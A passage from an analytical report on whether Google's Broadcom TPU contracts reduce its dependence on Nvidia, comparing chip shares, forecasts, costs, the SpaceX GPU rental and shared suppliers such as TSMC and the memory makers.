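In August, 郑 described Google's growing use of TPUs as a way to escape sole reliance on Nvidia's GPUs. The Broadcom agreement looks like a further step in that direction, but Google still needs outside chipmakers to help supply chips for its own models, to provide the Nvidia GPUs that some cloud customers ask for, and to manufacture the chips it designs. The agreement gives Google a surer supply of TPUs for its own models. It does little to reduce Google's need for Nvidia GPUs to rent to customers who prefer them, and Google still depends on the same factories and memory makers.

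### The TPU share of Google's hardware

Google got most of its AI computing power from TPUs before it signed the agreement. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world's total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). If Google's other chips came to about 1 million, the TPU share was between 76% and 82%. The other large cloud companies and Meta got most of their computing power from Nvidia chips.

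An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so one Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in memory and software, and says the conversion is most accurate for training.

In February 2026, the research firm TrendForce expected TPU servers to make up nearly 78% of the AI servers shipped to Google that year. In August, a TrendForce research manager told 郑 that the share would be about 70%. If the number of TPU servers stayed the same, the lower share would mean about 50% more GPU servers than forecast in February. The August figure is better because it is newer, though neither source explains the change.

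Google is unusual on either figure. The same manager expected custom chips to reach about 40% at Amazon. TrendForce (2026) expected 27.8% of AI servers shipped worldwide in 2026 to use custom chips and 69.7% to use GPUs.

### Why a share of servers can mislead

Two forecasts from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher and research firm, differ on whether Nvidia or Google will lead in 2027, because one counts chips and the other counts servers. In October, *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) put Nvidia ahead with 9.1 million chips, or 35.1% of the market, against 8.0 million, or 30.9%, for Google. Six weeks later, *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) put Google ahead, with more than 40% of 4.65 million AI servers.

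Both forecasts can be right. Forty percent of 4.65 million servers is 1.86 million, so 8.0 million TPUs would be about four per server, which matches Google's four-chip trays. Nvidia would have fewer servers with more chips in each.

Chips also differ greatly in speed and price. In the following example, Google installs 100 AI servers with four chips each. Seventy servers use TPU 8t training chips, at an assumed $15,000 per chip, and the other 30 use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, at an assumed $50,000 per chip.

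| | 70 TPU servers | 30 GPU servers | TPU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 3.5 exaflops | 4.2 exaflops | 46% |
| Cost of the chips | $4.2 million | $6.0 million | 41% |

TPUs make up 70% of the servers here but less than half of the computing power and the spending. The TPU share of computing power would be higher with older Nvidia chips, which are closer to TPUs in speed. That helps explain how Epoch AI could arrive at a TPU share of almost 80% for the chips Google owned at the end of 2025.

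Google also actually spent more on Nvidia hardware than on TPUs in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips that year, and that it accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue, or roughly $18 billion. TPUs were therefore about 41% of the combined total. Their true share was probably higher, because the Nvidia figure includes networking and other equipment, while the TPU figure covers only the chips.

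### Google's own models

Google had more than enough TPUs for its leading AI lab at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents (range 1.0 to 2.5 million). Even the top of that range is below 3.1 million, the lowest estimate of Google's TPU fleet.

Google also rented TPUs to Anthropic, which used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from Google and Amazon combined. If all of that capacity had come from Google's TPUs, Anthropic and DeepMind together would have needed 2.8 million of the nearly 4 million H100-equivalents available. The rest could go to search, advertising and other cloud customers. Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 on TPUs, so it didn't need Nvidia's technology to build a leading model, though these figures don't rule out that DeepMind used some GPUs.

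An industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI said that TPUs were better for Google to deploy, but that it had to install large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it didn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centers. A long supply contract could reduce this reliance if Broadcom delivers more TPUs than Google would otherwise have got.

### Cloud customers who want Nvidia

Google's purchases from Nvidia have grown along with its TPU fleet. By August 2024 it had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. Some buyers cancelled or delayed GB200 orders after the racks overheated, but Epoch AI estimates that Google's share of Nvidia's data center revenue rose slightly in 2025, from about 8% in 2024. Nvidia's revenue was growing fast, so Google must have spent considerably more.

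The 9% figure for 2025 is uncertain. Epoch AI extrapolated it from older analyst estimates and gave Google and Amazon the same share for lack of better evidence. It considers both 5% or less and 15% unlikely. Those bounds would put Google's spending between about $10 billion and $30 billion.

Google rents many of these GPUs to customers. Nvidia's chips are still the most popular among companies that rent AI computing, so Google could lose business to other clouds if it stopped offering them. Google can't easily substitute another brand of GPU either. It considered renting out AMD's AI chips but decided against it because customers showed little interest, according to Epoch AI.

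Google is therefore buying Nvidia's newest systems as well. According to 郑, Nvidia said in July that Vera Rubin racks were already running at Google Cloud. Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the AI chip market through the end of the decade. If that is roughly right, Google Cloud will need to stock Nvidia's chips for as long as the Broadcom agreement lasts.

The agreement gives customers no new reason to switch from Nvidia chips to TPUs. TorchTPU, software that lets PyTorch programs run on TPUs, could do more to reduce Google's reliance on Nvidia, since it removes one of the main reasons customers ask for Nvidia chips.

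### Renting GPUs from SpaceX

Two months after Broadcom disclosed its contracts, Google agreed to rent more Nvidia chips. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, will provide Google with 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus processors and memory, from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Euronews (2026). Google will pay $920 million a month, or about $30 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

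Google told The Next Web that the deal was "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, because demand had been higher than it expected. Google is therefore renting Nvidia chips for a product of its own that TPUs can run. It called the deal short-term, but 33 months is a long time to rent capacity for a company that expects to have plenty of TPUs within a year. SpaceX may have insisted on the length.

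The price is unusually high, at about $8,400 a month per GPU, or $11.50 an hour. Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips rent for $3 an hour when it checked another company's revenue. Over the full term, Google will pay about $276,000 per GPU, more than five times the purchase price of a GB200 and its share of the rack. The fee also covers electricity, buildings and other equipment, but Google is probably paying most of the premium to get working capacity quickly.

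That weakens the deal as evidence that Google relies on Nvidia. Google needed chips that were already installed and had power, and SpaceX's happened to be made by Nvidia. The deal is also small compared with Google's fleet. Depending on the model, 110,000 GPUs would be equivalent to about 110,000 to 275,000 H100s, or 2% to 6% of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025.

Google may rent more computing capacity from SpaceX. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November that Google was interested, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). SpaceX would be the seller, however, and the companies have announced no new agreement. Musk also said that electricity was a bigger bottleneck than chips. If he is right, Google could get all the TPUs it needs from Broadcom and still need to rent from companies with spare power.

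### What TPU and GPU computing cost

Google has good reason to replace GPUs where it can if TPUs are cheaper, but Broadcom and Nvidia disagree about whether they are. Broadcom's Hock Tan said in September that custom chips cost less than half as much as GPUs. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin has the lowest cost per token and the highest performance per watt, according to 郑. Both companies are promoting their own products, and they measure different things. If a TPU system cost half as much as a GPU system but produced only 40% as many tokens, Tan would be right about the price, but each token would cost 25% more.

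Epoch AI sells neither kind of chip, and figures in its account of its methods allow a rough comparison for an outside buyer. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

- Anthropic's $21 billion of orders pays for one gigawatt of Ironwood racks, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips.
- A GB200 costs $50,000 with its share of the rack and network. Epoch AI gives this as an upper limit.
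- The chips run constantly for five years, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling, buildings and staff are left out.

| | Ironwood | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per chip | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Power per chip, with its share of the servers and network | 1.7 kilowatts | 2.1 kilowatts |
| Electricity over five years | $6,000 | $7,300 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 2.3 | 2.5 |
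| Total cost per H100-equivalent | $17,800 | $22,900 |

On these assumptions, the buyer saves about 22% by choosing TPUs. That is a useful saving but much less than half.

The price of the TPU is the weakest assumption. Investors are providing about $35 billion for somewhat more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's racks. If all of that paid for 600,000 chips and their racks, each TPU would cost about $58,000 and the GPU would be cheaper. The financing may well cover other equipment and costs, but either chip could easily be the cheaper one for an outside buyer.

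The table also uses peak speeds, which no program reaches. If engineers get 40% of the peak from a GPU, they need to get at least 31% from the TPU to break even. A company that has spent years tuning its programs for Nvidia might fall short of that at first. Google's engineers, by contrast, have written software for TPUs for more than ten years.

Google also pays less for TPUs than Anthropic does. Epoch AI estimates that Google received roughly 2 million of them in 2025, so the $12 billion to $13 billion it paid comes to $6,000 to $6,500 per chip. Many of those chips were older and slower than Ironwood. If each was about as fast as an H100, and boards, racks and networking doubled its cost, Google would have paid about $12,500 per H100-equivalent before electricity, compared with $20,000 for a GB200. This is a guess, but a saving of more than a third would explain why Google uses GPUs mainly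 when customers want them or TPUs run short.

### Whether Google has exchanged Nvidia for Broadcom

Like Nvidia, Broadcom is an outside chipmaker. Google has committed a great deal of money to it, and Broadcom says it owns important parts of the TPU design.

But Google has much more control over a TPU than over a GPU. Nvidia decides what goes into a GPU, writes most of the software that makes it fast, and sets the price. Google can't take Nvidia's design to another company and ask for a cheaper version. With a TPU, Google owns the architecture, the compiler and the network design, and it can hire a different company to do the rest. It has evidently done this with the 8t, which MediaTek very likely helped design. Google's customers can generally run programs written for one TPU on another, whichever partner worked on the chip.

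I think the reply mostly succeeds, because a supplier has less power over a customer that can replace it. But Google has to redo a lot of work when it changes partners. It can take its architecture to a new company but not Broadcom's finished layout. The new partner has to supply its own SerDes, fit them to Google's design, develop a package and test the result. This is easier when Google designs the compute die itself, as it reportedly did for 8t, because the new partner has less of the chip to replace.

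### How quickly Google could change partners

If Google decided this month to replace Broadcom entirely, it would probably not have its first replacement chip until sometime between December 2028 and December 2029, because a TPU takes two to three years to design and deploy. Broadcom is already working on TPUs for 2028 and 2029, and Google would have to buy at least some of them or face a shortage.

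Recent experience with other partners is consistent with this. MediaTek made its first shipments 18 months after The Information reported on its work with Google, though design may have started well before the report. Marvell, which signed in July 2026, expects most of the extra sales to come after early 2028.

Google can shift orders between existing chips much faster. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects it to do so in 2027 by taking fewer of Broadcom's 8i chips and more of MediaTek's 8t. Having two partners gives Google some protection within a year, though MediaTek would need enough wafers, memory and packaging to fill the larger order.

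Google is also moving to a new TPU design every six months, according to plans it presented at a trade show in Taiwan in September (Lin, 2026, *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months*). If each design takes two and a half years, Google must have about five in development at once, compared with two or three if it released one a year. The faster cycle gives Google more chances to choose a new partner, but each chip still takes just as long to develop. The faster cycle also makes it harder to leave Broadcom altogether, because other companies would need enough engineers to take over several designs at the same time.

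The dollar commitment makes leaving Broadcom more expensive. For example, if Google had promised to spend $20 billion a year through 2029 and wanted to leave at the end of 2027, it would still have to spend $40 billion on Broadcom's chips. In this respect, the contract makes Google more dependent on Broadcom than it was when it placed orders only six months to a year ahead.

### The suppliers that every partner shares

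Google would still depend on TSMC if it changed partners, since TSMC also makes Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia and Broadcom are the two largest customers for TSMC's CoWoS packaging, according to the TrendForce manager who spoke to 郑. A serious interruption at TSMC would cut off the supply of both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, Google's main alternative.

Intel is the most likely way to reduce that risk. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's claim that growing TPU volumes could push Google to use Intel's factories. Google reportedly already plans to have Intel package some TPUs and make a networking chip. Having Intel make the TPU dies would be a much bigger change, because engineers design a chip's physical layout for one factory's process and would have to redo much of it for another. It would also add another outside chipmaker,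 though Google could then choose between two.

Memory may be an even harder problem. *Data Center AI Chips Could Change the Winners* (Castellano, 2026) notes that custom chips carry fewer memory stacks than GPUs. This is true of the 8t, with six stacks and 216 gigabytes of HBM, compared with Vera Rubin's 288 gigabytes. But Google needs about 2.8 of these TPUs, with about 600 gigabytes in total, to match one Vera Rubin's peak 4-bit speed.

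The result is similar for inference, where memory speed often matters more. About 2.6 of the 8i chips would match Vera Rubin's memory speed, and together they hold about 740 gigabytes. By these measures, Google would need more than twice as much HBM if it replaced Vera Rubin with TPUs. Nvidia's newer memory is faster and probably more expensive, so the difference in cost would be smaller than the difference in quantity. Even so, replacing GPUs with TPUs could make Google more dependent on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

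DIGITIMES also expects shortages of package substrates, circuit boards with many layers, and T-Glass, a glass fabric that expands very little when heated. These shortages could limit both Google and Nvidia. Nvidia is even considering a version of Rubin Ultra, a future GPU, with less HBM. Electricity is another shared constraint. According to DIGITIMES, power shortages have left North American AI data centers with a large stock of unfinished equipment.

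### What the April contracts changed

Google had gained most of its independence from Nvidia before April 2026, through the TPUs it already owned. Broadcom helped with much of this, but under earlier arrangements.

The new contracts can't account for much of Google's hardware in 2026 either. Broadcom began shipping production units of 8i within four months of the filing, so engineers must have started designing it years earlier. Google would almost certainly have bought that chip without a long-term agreement.

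The contracts should have more effect from 2027 to 2029. Google committed money in advance, which made it easier for Broadcom to reserve wafers and memory and could increase the supply of TPUs in those years. The extra TPUs could replace GPUs that Google would have bought only because it was short of its own chips.

DIGITIMES expects Google's TPU shipments to rise from about 3.4 million in 2026 to 8.0 million in 2027, though it published that forecast before Kuo reported the cut to 8i. The Broadcom contract would account for only part of such an increase, because MediaTek will supply some of the chips. Anthropic and other outside buyers will take some of the TPUs, and those chips won't reduce Google's own purchases from Nvidia.
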